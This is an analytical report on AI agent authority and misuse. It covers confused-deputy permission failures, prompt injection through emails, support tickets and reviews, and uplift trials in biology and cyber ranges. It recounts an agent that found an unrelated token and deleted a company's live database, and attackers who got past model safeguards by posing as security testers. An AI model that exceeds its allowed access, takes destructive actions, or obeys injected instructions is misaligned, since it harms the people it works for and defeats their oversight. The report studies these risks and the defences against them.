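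Another question is whether agents make users more able to cause harm, and which users. Uplift trials can measure this, provided that the comparison group keeps the search engines, scripts and colleagues it would normally have. If novices gained a lot and experts gained little, each side of the debate would be right about different users.

The last unknown is how often agents misread what their users want. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and whether an agent is safer than a person depends on it.

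## Whether delegated permissions keep an agent within its user's authority

In working systems, whether an agent stays within its user's authority depends largely on whose permissions the system checks. With on-behalf-of access, a service checks each request against the user's permissions. Other agents have their own credentials, and some come across credentials that nobody meant them to have. Either kind of credential can let an agent act outside A, the set of actions its user has permission to take. An agent can also stay inside A while acting for someone else, such as the sender of an email it reads.

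### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a designer of operating systems, described the basic problem in 1988, long before AI agents. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare lost its billing records in five steps:

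1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. The billing records were also in SYSX, where ordinary users had no permission to write.
4. A user ran the compiler and gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
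5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to SYSX, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers added the permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one each action used. It should have written debugging output under the user's authority, and the attempt to overwrite the billing file would then have failed.

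The obvious patches don't work well. The compiler could block debugging output to anywhere in SYSX, but someone with proper access might want it there. It could block the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one.

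*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This definition is useful but seems too broad, because it also covers many services that work as intended. A cash machine, for example, changes the bank's ledger for customers who could never edit it themselves. Tymshare's users presumably could not write to the statistics file either, yet the compiler wrote to it whenever they ran the program, as the engineers intended. The trouble at Tymshare was that authority meant for one purpose was used for another, which a check on the compiler's identity could not detect.

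### Agents with accounts of their own

Suppose a company builds a personnel assistant for all its staff, and the assistant runs under its own service account. The account can read the whole personnel database because managers need salary figures. A junior employee asks what the rest of the team earns. The model requests the figures, the permission check passes because the service account may read them, and the assistant gives the employee figures that only managers may see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar salary request as its example of a confused deputy.

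The company could tell the model not to show salary data to junior staff, but then the protection depends on the model following that instruction. On-behalf-of access works much better here, because the database would check the junior employee's permissions and deny the request.

An ordinary reporting program on the same account would be less dangerous, since it runs only the queries its programmers wrote. SANS, a security training organisation, makes this contrast but goes too far in concluding that an agent becomes a confused deputy because of how it operates, not because of a configuration error. Ordinary code can also be a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was, and configuration errors explain many of the problems companies see with agents.

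Employees can build agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio without much programming. Microsoft (2026) lists ten misconfigurations that it repeatedly finds there, including agents that run on their maker's login and so give every user the maker's permissions. Makers often choose this setting for convenience while testing and leave it in place when they publish. If the maker is a manager with access to salary figures, a junior employee can get them from the agent without any trickery. For connectors, Microsoft makes the end user's own login the default and warns makers who change it. Administrators can also block the use of makers' logins altogether, but someone has to notice that this is needed.

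In one well-documented case, outsiders benefited from High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted account recovery system. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, they could use it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that instructions on Telegram showed how to get Meta's support assistant to add an email address to an existing account during a password reset. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), a flaw let attackers send resets to addresses not connected to the account. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that an intruder might have seen their contact details, date of birth, direct messages and posts, and information in connected accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected.

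The person asking for the reset had authority over at most their own account, while Meta's system could start a reset for any account, so the permission version of the equivalence claim plainly failed. It is harder to judge how much the AI contributed, because Meta's notice blames a bug in its recovery system without mentioning AI, and a simple web form with the same bug would have let the same people in. Eini's design would have put the missing check in the code that sends the reset, where it would work regardless of the model's output.

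An earlier incident at Meta sounds more like the salary example, but it was not a case of a confused deputy. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. An agent had given one employee inaccurate advice, and the harm happened because someone believed it.

### Instructions from outsiders

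Checking the user's permissions does not help if the request comes from somebody else. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it's working on as text. In the comments below *AI Agents Security*, Eini compares this to a database system that has no reliable way to separate a command from the words a customer typed into a form. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent instructions.

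Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent could cause a payment that its user did not request. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the agent forwards that request to a second agent that handles finance, without including the restriction to read-only access. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment tool accepts the request. The payment service can verify which program sent the request but has no way to detect that it originated with a stranger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of this weakness to training, because developers generally do not teach models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

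With on-behalf-of access, as in Henry's gift-card example, the agent's reach R stays within its user's permissions A (R ⊆ A). But the agent can take actions outside Aₓ, the set of actions the outsider is permitted to take. The equivalence claim compares an agent with its user, so it can be true of every agent in a company while outsiders gain powers that nobody gave them.

Employees can also use agents to exceed their own permissions. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can call on one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security firm AppOmni had found that these agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, not those of the person who planted the malicious text. In AppOmni's tests, according to CyberScoop, users with few privileges could place instructions in a data field for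 a more privileged user's agent to process later. A junior employee without access to the personnel database might leave instructions in a support ticket for a manager's agent to read.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to describe the risks. The reply is fair as far as permissions go, because the agent did nothing that the manager was forbidden to do. But it offers little reassurance to the manager's company, which granted those permissions assuming that the manager would decide how to use them.

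Models vary widely in how often they follow such instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which hidden text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high volumes of work, 60.3%. One flagship never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models always did. Wording also mattered. One model attempted the action in 28.3% of trials when the hidden text was crude and in all of them when the text fitted the task. The test measured attempts in a sandbox, where no real damage was possible, and the rates depend on which models and tasks it included. Still, a company that relies on its model to refuse needs to know how that particular model behaves.

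Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that strangers can trick people as well as agents, but argues that organisations already recognise the manipulation of staff as an attack and train people to resist it. An agent's inputs take less effort to reach, and organisations have less experience defending them. A fraudster who telephones employees must persuade them one at a time, whereas one web page may reach every agent that opens it.

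### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. No outsider was involved. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS had given the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

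To do this, the agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. According to Crane, it gave full authority over Railway's API, including the power to delete volumes, and Railway had not warned PocketOS of this when the token was created. The agent sent one request, which in nine seconds deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had customers arriving and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

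Railway describes the credential differently. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had access to the entire account, the broadest type Railway offered. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but its process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane, however, says that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource.

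The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes can be limited to one environment, and only the separate system for third-party apps is described as having more granular permissions. A token limited to staging would probably have saved the database. But a token for managing the live service's domains would have had to work in the live environment, where it might still have allowed deletion. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains.

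Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway both said the data was back. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, but the deletion had made them look unavailable.

In one sense, PocketOS clearly had an authority it did not know about. The company owned the account and could delete its own database. *Proof-of-Continuity* also explains that token systems generally let whoever holds a token use every privilege attached to it. Railway's servers therefore treated the agent's request like one from any other script. If A means everything the user may do, the agent stayed within A.

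But PocketOS had not given the agent that authority for this task, or even given it the token. Someone who leaves a key in a drawer, thinking it opens only the shed, has not agreed to let the gardener use it to enter the house, even if they own both buildings. The agent stayed within A on the broad reading but went far outside it on the narrow one. Railway's software enforced the broad reading, which allowed the worst outcome that PocketOS had reason to fear.

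Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but Dykstra's warning seems more apt: a model's explanation may be an after-the-fact story that does not match the process behind the action. The useful evidence is that the rules were text addressed to the model, and nothing in Railway's interface enforced them.

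India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found that agents used in testing had reached live systems at Indian organisations, partly through exposed credentials and overly permissive cloud roles (reported in Kanchwala, 2026, *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*).

### How authority grows over time

PocketOS's token was dangerous partly because it remained usable long after the one job it was created for. Permissions that a user deliberately grants to an agent can also outlast their purpose.

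Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, call this "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure and found 44 of this type. In 28 of the 44, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it made and carried out decisions between its user's interventions. The databases contain only incidents that people noticed and reported, so the counts can't show how common the problem is.

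One of the 44 involved Microsoft Copilot and GitHub, a site where developers store code. Copilot continued to return cached content, some of which included keys and tokens, from more than 20,000 repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot gained no new permission, but the cached copies remained available to it after the owners withdrew access.

On-behalf-of access has the same gap, because permission checks don't cover what an agent has already read. Suppose an employee may read a file on Monday but loses that right on Friday. A service that checks permissions at each request will refuse the employee's agent on Friday. But if the agent read the file on Monday and kept the contents in its memory, it can still disclose them on Friday without sending the service a request, even though they are now outside the employee's authority.

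Memory can also preserve an outsider's instructions. A commenter on Eini's post describes a shopper who asks an agent to list only drills without complaints about overheating, which requires the agent to read strangers' reviews. Hidden text in a review can do little harm if the agent only produces a list. But if the shopper later uses the same session to change the cart or the account, the hidden text is still there and the agent has more powerful tools.

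Long tasks create similar problems when they are not shut down properly. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a working token after the user has cancelled the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that subordinate agents may keep running after someone stops the agent supervising them, and it recommends that permission changes interrupt work already under way. Microsoft's list of misconfigurations includes agents whose owners have left the company. These agents may keep running and reading data with nobody responsible for them.

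Two permissions can also be dangerous in combination, like reading private files and sending messages. Suppose an agent gains one permission a week and nobody removes any. After a year it has 52, which make 1,326 possible pairs, although each task may have needed only one or two permissions. If each permission expired after four weeks, the agent would never have more than four, which make six pairs. Most pairs are probably harmless, but with only six, a reviewer could check them all in a few minutes.

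### Narrower scopes, expiry and separate identities

Developers usually narrow an agent's authority by restricting which tools it has. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict the tools, but none strictly checks the details of each request by default. If a developer gives an agent a tool for issuing refunds, the software checks that the request has the right format, but the model chooses the amount and the recipient.

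Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It blocks a request unless the tool is on a list of permitted tools, restricted details such as the recipient match approved values, and any amount of money is below a set limit. Some actions also need a one-time key, which limits repeats. No language model takes part in the decision. The people who run the agent must write the rules without using anything the model has produced, because otherwise an attacker who controls the model could change the rules too.

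In the tests, an ordinary LangChain agent changed a payout to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate blocked the identical request. It also blocked all 48 requests that Mellafe Zuvic had disguised, for instance with invisible characters. Those requests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted an amount that was not a number. An AI attacker that was given the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. These are good results, but ScopeGate's developer ran the tests and the payments were simulated.

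The evidence on usefulness is much weaker. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless requests. Even if those ten were a random sample of ordinary work, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of wrongful refusals as high as 26%. Writing the rules is probably a bigger problem. A list of approved recipients would hardly affect a company that pays the same suppliers every month. But an agent that books hotels would have to wait for a person to approve each unfamiliar one, and finding unfamiliar hotels may be the reason for having the agent.

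Strict rules also leave gaps. ScopeGate would allow a wrong payment to an approved supplier if the amount was under the ceiling. It does not restrict what the agent writes to its user, so it would not stop the assistant from repeating salaries it had already read. *DelegateGuard* follows Hardy's approach more closely by tying permissions to a purpose and tracking who holds them and where they came from. This addresses the cause of the Tymshare problem more directly. However, someone still has to state the purpose precisely enough for a computer to check, and people often give agents tasks they have only partly specified.

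Making tokens expire is simpler. If PocketOS's token had stopped working after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. But an agent can still do a lot of damage before a short-lived token expires. If a task ends at a random moment during the life of a one-hour token and nobody revokes it, the agent keeps its access for another thirty minutes on average, which is enough time for two hundred deletions at nine seconds each. Expiry also interrupts unattended work. An agent that watches prices overnight needs some way to renew its access, which brings back much of the persistence that expiry was supposed to remove.

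If a company gives an agent its own identity in place of the user's, the agent becomes a service account, and the junior employee can see the salaries. If a request must instead satisfy both the agent's limits and the user's, the agent can have less authority than the person it serves, and the company can tell from its records which of them acted. This arrangement would also prevent an agent from counting as an engineer in a review that requires two people, as Wang and colleagues say Amazon's Kiro did. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes requiring cryptographic proof that connects every agent's authority, through any chain of other agents, to a permission that a person granted. The proof would establish where the authority came from, but not whether the person would approve of how the agent uses it.

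None of the three remedies covers all the cases:

| Case | Narrower scope | Expiry | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior employee asks an assistant on a service account for salaries | Works only if managers lose the answers too | No effect | Already in place, and part of the problem |
| Employee plants text for a manager's agent | Limits the damage | Little effect | Helps if the agent has fewer permissions than the manager |
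| Agent finds PocketOS's token | Works if the token covers only domains | Works if the token has expired | No effect if the agent can use the token |
| Copilot returns content that owners have made private | No effect | Works if the cached copies expire | No effect |

Railway's main change after the deletion was to add a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its programming interface, so that people can undo them. Its website already had this delay, but the interface had deleted volumes at once. The delay barely inconveniences legitimate users, and it limits the damage from a wrongly authorised action even when a token grants far too much access or the agent has misunderstood its task. It would not have helped the Instagram users whose messages strangers may have read, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

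## Whether agents let harmful users do what they could not do alone

A user who means harm often has no authority over the target, so limiting an agent to its user's permissions doesn't determine what that user can do with it. The equivalence claim to test is therefore the one about ability, R ⊆ F, under which an agent adds nothing to what its user could do alone.

### How a trial measures uplift

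Uplift is the gain a person gets from using an AI system. Researchers cannot observe it directly by having the same person do a task with and without the system, because the person learns from the first attempt. Instead, they recruit similar people, randomly assign each to work with or without the system, give everyone the same task, and compare the two groups' results. Ideally, whoever scores the results does not know which group they came from. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or determined than those who don't, and might do better for that reason alone.

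Researchers can report uplift as the difference between the AI group's success rate and the control group's, or as the ratio of the two. If 1% of the control group and 4% of the AI group succeed, that is a fourfold increase but only three more successes per hundred people. The importance of that increase depends on how many people try and how bad each success is.

The answer depends largely on the control group. Suppose 40 people in 100 complete a task with an agent. Without it, 2 in 100 might succeed using printed books, 10 using a search engine, and 38 if they can pay a specialist. The success rate with the agent is then 20, 4 or about 1.05 times the rate without it, even though the agent and the task are the same. All three figures are correct, because the ratio is different for each kind of user. The control group should therefore match the harmful users being studied.

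The control group's skill also affects which gains a trial can detect. If experts already succeed 95% of the time, their success rate can hardly rise, and any benefit will show up as time saved. A trial that measured only success rates would show almost no uplift for experts, even if an agent let them finish in a tenth of the time.

### Novices and biology

Two studies from February 2026 tested novices on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control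 group's devices, and assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

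Other measures mostly favoured the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave a modest benefit, but the data do not rule out the possibility that they gave none.

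*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Its 57 novices answered hard questions or wrote code for eight sets of test problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5 times, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

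Only part of this study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to one condition. The other ten alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. This allowed each person's results to be compared across conditions, but with only ten people, the findings depend a lot on who they happened to be. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice.

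One set of problems in the same study shows how much the control group's resources matter. For a long virology problem, everyone received the key published paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' advantage had been in finding the paper, so giving it to everyone removed that advantage. The models' refusals and an omission from the participants' instructions make this result less certain, but the explanation is plausible.

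The two studies may not disagree much, because their tasks were different. On a computer-based task, a model can produce the whole answer, and the participant mainly has to recognise and submit it. In a laboratory, somebody still has to handle the equipment, keep samples clean and notice when cells look unhealthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice would struggle to notice.

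The scoring also differed, because Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while a laboratory participant had to complete three tasks to count as a success. If someone has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. Raising each chance to 50% would nearly double that to 12.5%, so a modest gain per task could produce a proportionally larger gain in overall success.

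An average can also hide large gains by a few people. If one novice in a hundred could go from failure to success with a model's help, a group of 77 would contain no such person nearly half the time. A trial of this size therefore offers limited reassurance about the risk from a rare, determined individual.

Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were well over a year old by December 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

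Participants also used the models mostly as advisers, so the results are weak evidence about agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which does bear on agents. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. If users' involvement lowers a model's performance, an agent that requires less input from its user may provide more uplift than a chatbot.

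### An agent that breaks into a network alone

Breaking into a computer network requires no laboratory, so an agent can do most or all of the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, as a company network with a design that had passed a security review and no deliberately planted way in.

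AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy range without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Progress was fast, as AISI had reported the first model to complete its older, weakly defended range only in April 2026. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

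The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes, and an alert company might well notice an intruder in that time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

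AISI's test did not measure uplift, because it had no low-skilled users and no control group. It is still relevant to what such users could do. Someone who knows nothing about hacking has a p₀ close to zero against a network like Zero Energy. Their chance of success with an agent is roughly

p₁ ≈ q × s

where q is the chance that the person gets the agent running against the target, and s is the chance that the agent then succeeds. Under AISI's conditions, s was close to one for both models.

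The test provides no information about q. To get that far, a user must obtain a capable model, get past its safeguards, connect it to the right tools, and usually find some initial access to the target. The user must then let the model work alone, or at least not make its performance worse. If one novice in five managed all this, and s fell to a half against a defended network, a tenth of novices would succeed where almost none had before. Those numbers are invented, but they show that q could be fairly low and uplift still large. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since $168 is probably less than a professional tester would charge for a day.

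After a break-in, the user still has to know what is worth taking and how to profit from it, although an agent may help with that too.

### What attackers have done with agents

Records of real attacks include what trials leave out, such as safeguards and defenders. But they have no control group, so nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without an agent. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which can see what banned users asked its models to do.

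Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earliest case, a spying operation. The company's September 2026 threat report adds many more, including cases involving a lone political activist and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment.

| Operation | Operator | Agent's share of the work | Targets | Agent's errors |
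|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, detected in September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% | About 30, some breached | Overstated its findings and claimed logins that did not work |
| Political hacking, spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist | Much of the scouting and code review, with no figure given | 42, at least 14 breached | None reported |
| Theft from a software provider and its customers | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | "Nearly all" | One provider and about 200 of its customers | None reported |

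The Hacker News (2025) reported that the group in the espionage case used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

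If the agent did 80–90% of the work, people did the rest, and their time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The agent's share of the skill may have been smaller than its share of the labour, because people may have kept the hardest part. Someone also had to check what the agent claimed to have found, because it made errors, and this took up some of the time saved.

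The activist's case better tests the ability version. According to Anthropic, the activist got into at least a third of the 42 targets, which included European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. One attack exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The activist used Claude to develop and debug the attack, which worked on at least four sites. They also built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of personal data.

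The case may show that AI turns low-level activists into serious threats, as Anthropic argues, but the activist's skill without AI is hard to judge. The activist had their own scanner for finding exposed keys, and Anthropic does not say how much of it they could have written alone. The lack of reported errors is not strong evidence either, because the activist had different AI models check one another's findings, which suggests some findings were wrong.

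The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate needed to know less about the victims' systems. Anthropic says operators of this kind often set a general goal, such as retrieving data from many targets, and leave the agent to work out each system. After breaching the software provider, the affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A skilled person might have learned any one of those systems in that time, but probably not all of them.

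Young people without credentials can be skilled hackers even without an agent's help. Two members of another group, which targeted about fifty organisations, were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering at a Chinese university. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

Anthropic measures uplift as how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of the harm an attacker does. It concludes, from informed judgement rather than measurement, that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. However, none of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases may understate what a similar attacker could do with a stronger agent.

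A broader sample gives some idea of ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of attacks involving Anthropic's models with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the sample was 832 banned accounts, 67.3% of which used AI to make malware or other attack tools. This shows what attackers wanted help with, but some of them could presumably have written the same tools themselves, only more slowly.

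### Skill, physical work, safeguards and defence

Experts have less to learn from an agent than novices do, but they may still gain a lot from using one. The clearest evidence is a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's report. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group had the skill to do this by hand, but agents made it much easier to repeat, and Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations. Such attackers may be able to carry out each action without agents, but not the whole campaign.

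Skill still matters. Anthropic reports that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. It also found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

Physical work is a stronger obstacle, at least for weapons. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired one, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, they asked Claude to help work out why. They still needed a working rocket, but the agent could help with each new attempt. Hong and colleagues' participants had an easier start than a real attacker would, because the researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and the materials. This obstacle does not protect victims of data theft, which requires no physical work.

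Safeguards reduce uplift if they stop harmful users from getting answers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one request through. But one accepted request rarely completes an attack. If an operation needs hundreds of requests, the model can refuse any of them, and the company's monitors have time to notice.

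In one of Anthropic's biology cases, safeguards seem to have worked roughly as intended. They confined a researcher studying dangerous strains of bird flu to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. It does not claim that the researcher meant harm. But a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude automatically sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The political activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, which made the traffic look like that of legitimate customers.

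Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of biology novices with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure may include participants who never triggered a refusal, so it doesn't show how often novices could get past one.

Users can also avoid a provider's safeguards by downloading an open-weight model, whose files are public, and running it themselves. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that on AISI's older range these models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. A full test cost $1.19 with the cheapest of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If the same delay applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it around mid-2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the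 more recent jumps in ability.

Defenders can use the same agents. A company can run one against its own network before an intruder does, giving it full access and the network's plans. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into. Defenders' use of agents is a good reason to expect that agents will also prevent some harm. But it doesn't support the ability version, which compares what one user can do against the same target with and without an agent.

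Some organisations will probably defend themselves better than others as attacks improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. A bank has staff who can do that and fix the problems they find, but a small firm often has nobody. Until recently, a small firm may have been safe mainly because it was not worth a skilled attacker's time. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make such targets worthwhile.

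## Whether agents that infer intent do harm their users did not choose

The choice version of the equivalence claim, H ⊆ W, requires every harmful action an agent takes (H) to be one its user would have chosen (W). It holds for the activist and the data thieves in Anthropic's threat report, who wanted the harm their agents did. It is harder to defend for people who mean no harm and give an agent an ordinary task, because the agent has to infer much of what they would choose.

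### How an agent fills the gaps in an instruction

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, without saying which files to delete or how much space is enough. The agent might set a sub-goal of finding large, unneeded files, and count a file as unneeded if nobody has opened it for two years. That rule works well for old video recordings, but it could also count tax records as unneeded, when the firm is keeping them in case somebody asks for them later.

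The agent must also guess what it may delete. The manager's account can delete files in every folder, including colleagues' folders, but this is weak evidence that the manager wants those files gone. A new employee would probably ask before deleting them. Finally, the agent must judge when to stop. The manager may only have wanted room for next week's backup, and if the agent tries to maximise free space, it will keep deleting well past that point. The later deletions are likely to be riskier, because the agent will delete the obvious rubbish first.

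Longer instructions help, but a manager who remembers to protect the tax records may forget the signed contracts. Over a long task, even small chances of guessing wrong can add up to a substantial risk. If an agent has probability g of matching the user's wishes on each of k independent guesses, it matches them on all k with probability gᵏ. With 20 guesses at 98% each, about a third of tasks would include something the user did not want. At 99.9% each, only 2% would. Most mismatches are trivial, like an odd folder name, so these figures overstate the harm.

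The agent can always ask. A question is worth asking when

(1 − g) × s > c

where s is the loss if the guess is wrong and c is the cost of interrupting the user. If there is a 1% chance that a file is the only copy of a contract worth $10,000, the expected loss is $100, which is far more than a minute of the manager's time. The same 1% chance would not justify a question about a file that anyone could download again.

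This rule depends on the agent's own estimate of g, so an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Requiring confirmation for every action with a large s, however confident the agent is, seems safer, but the user then has to answer some unnecessary questions and may stop reading them.

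### How OpenAI wants its models to read intent

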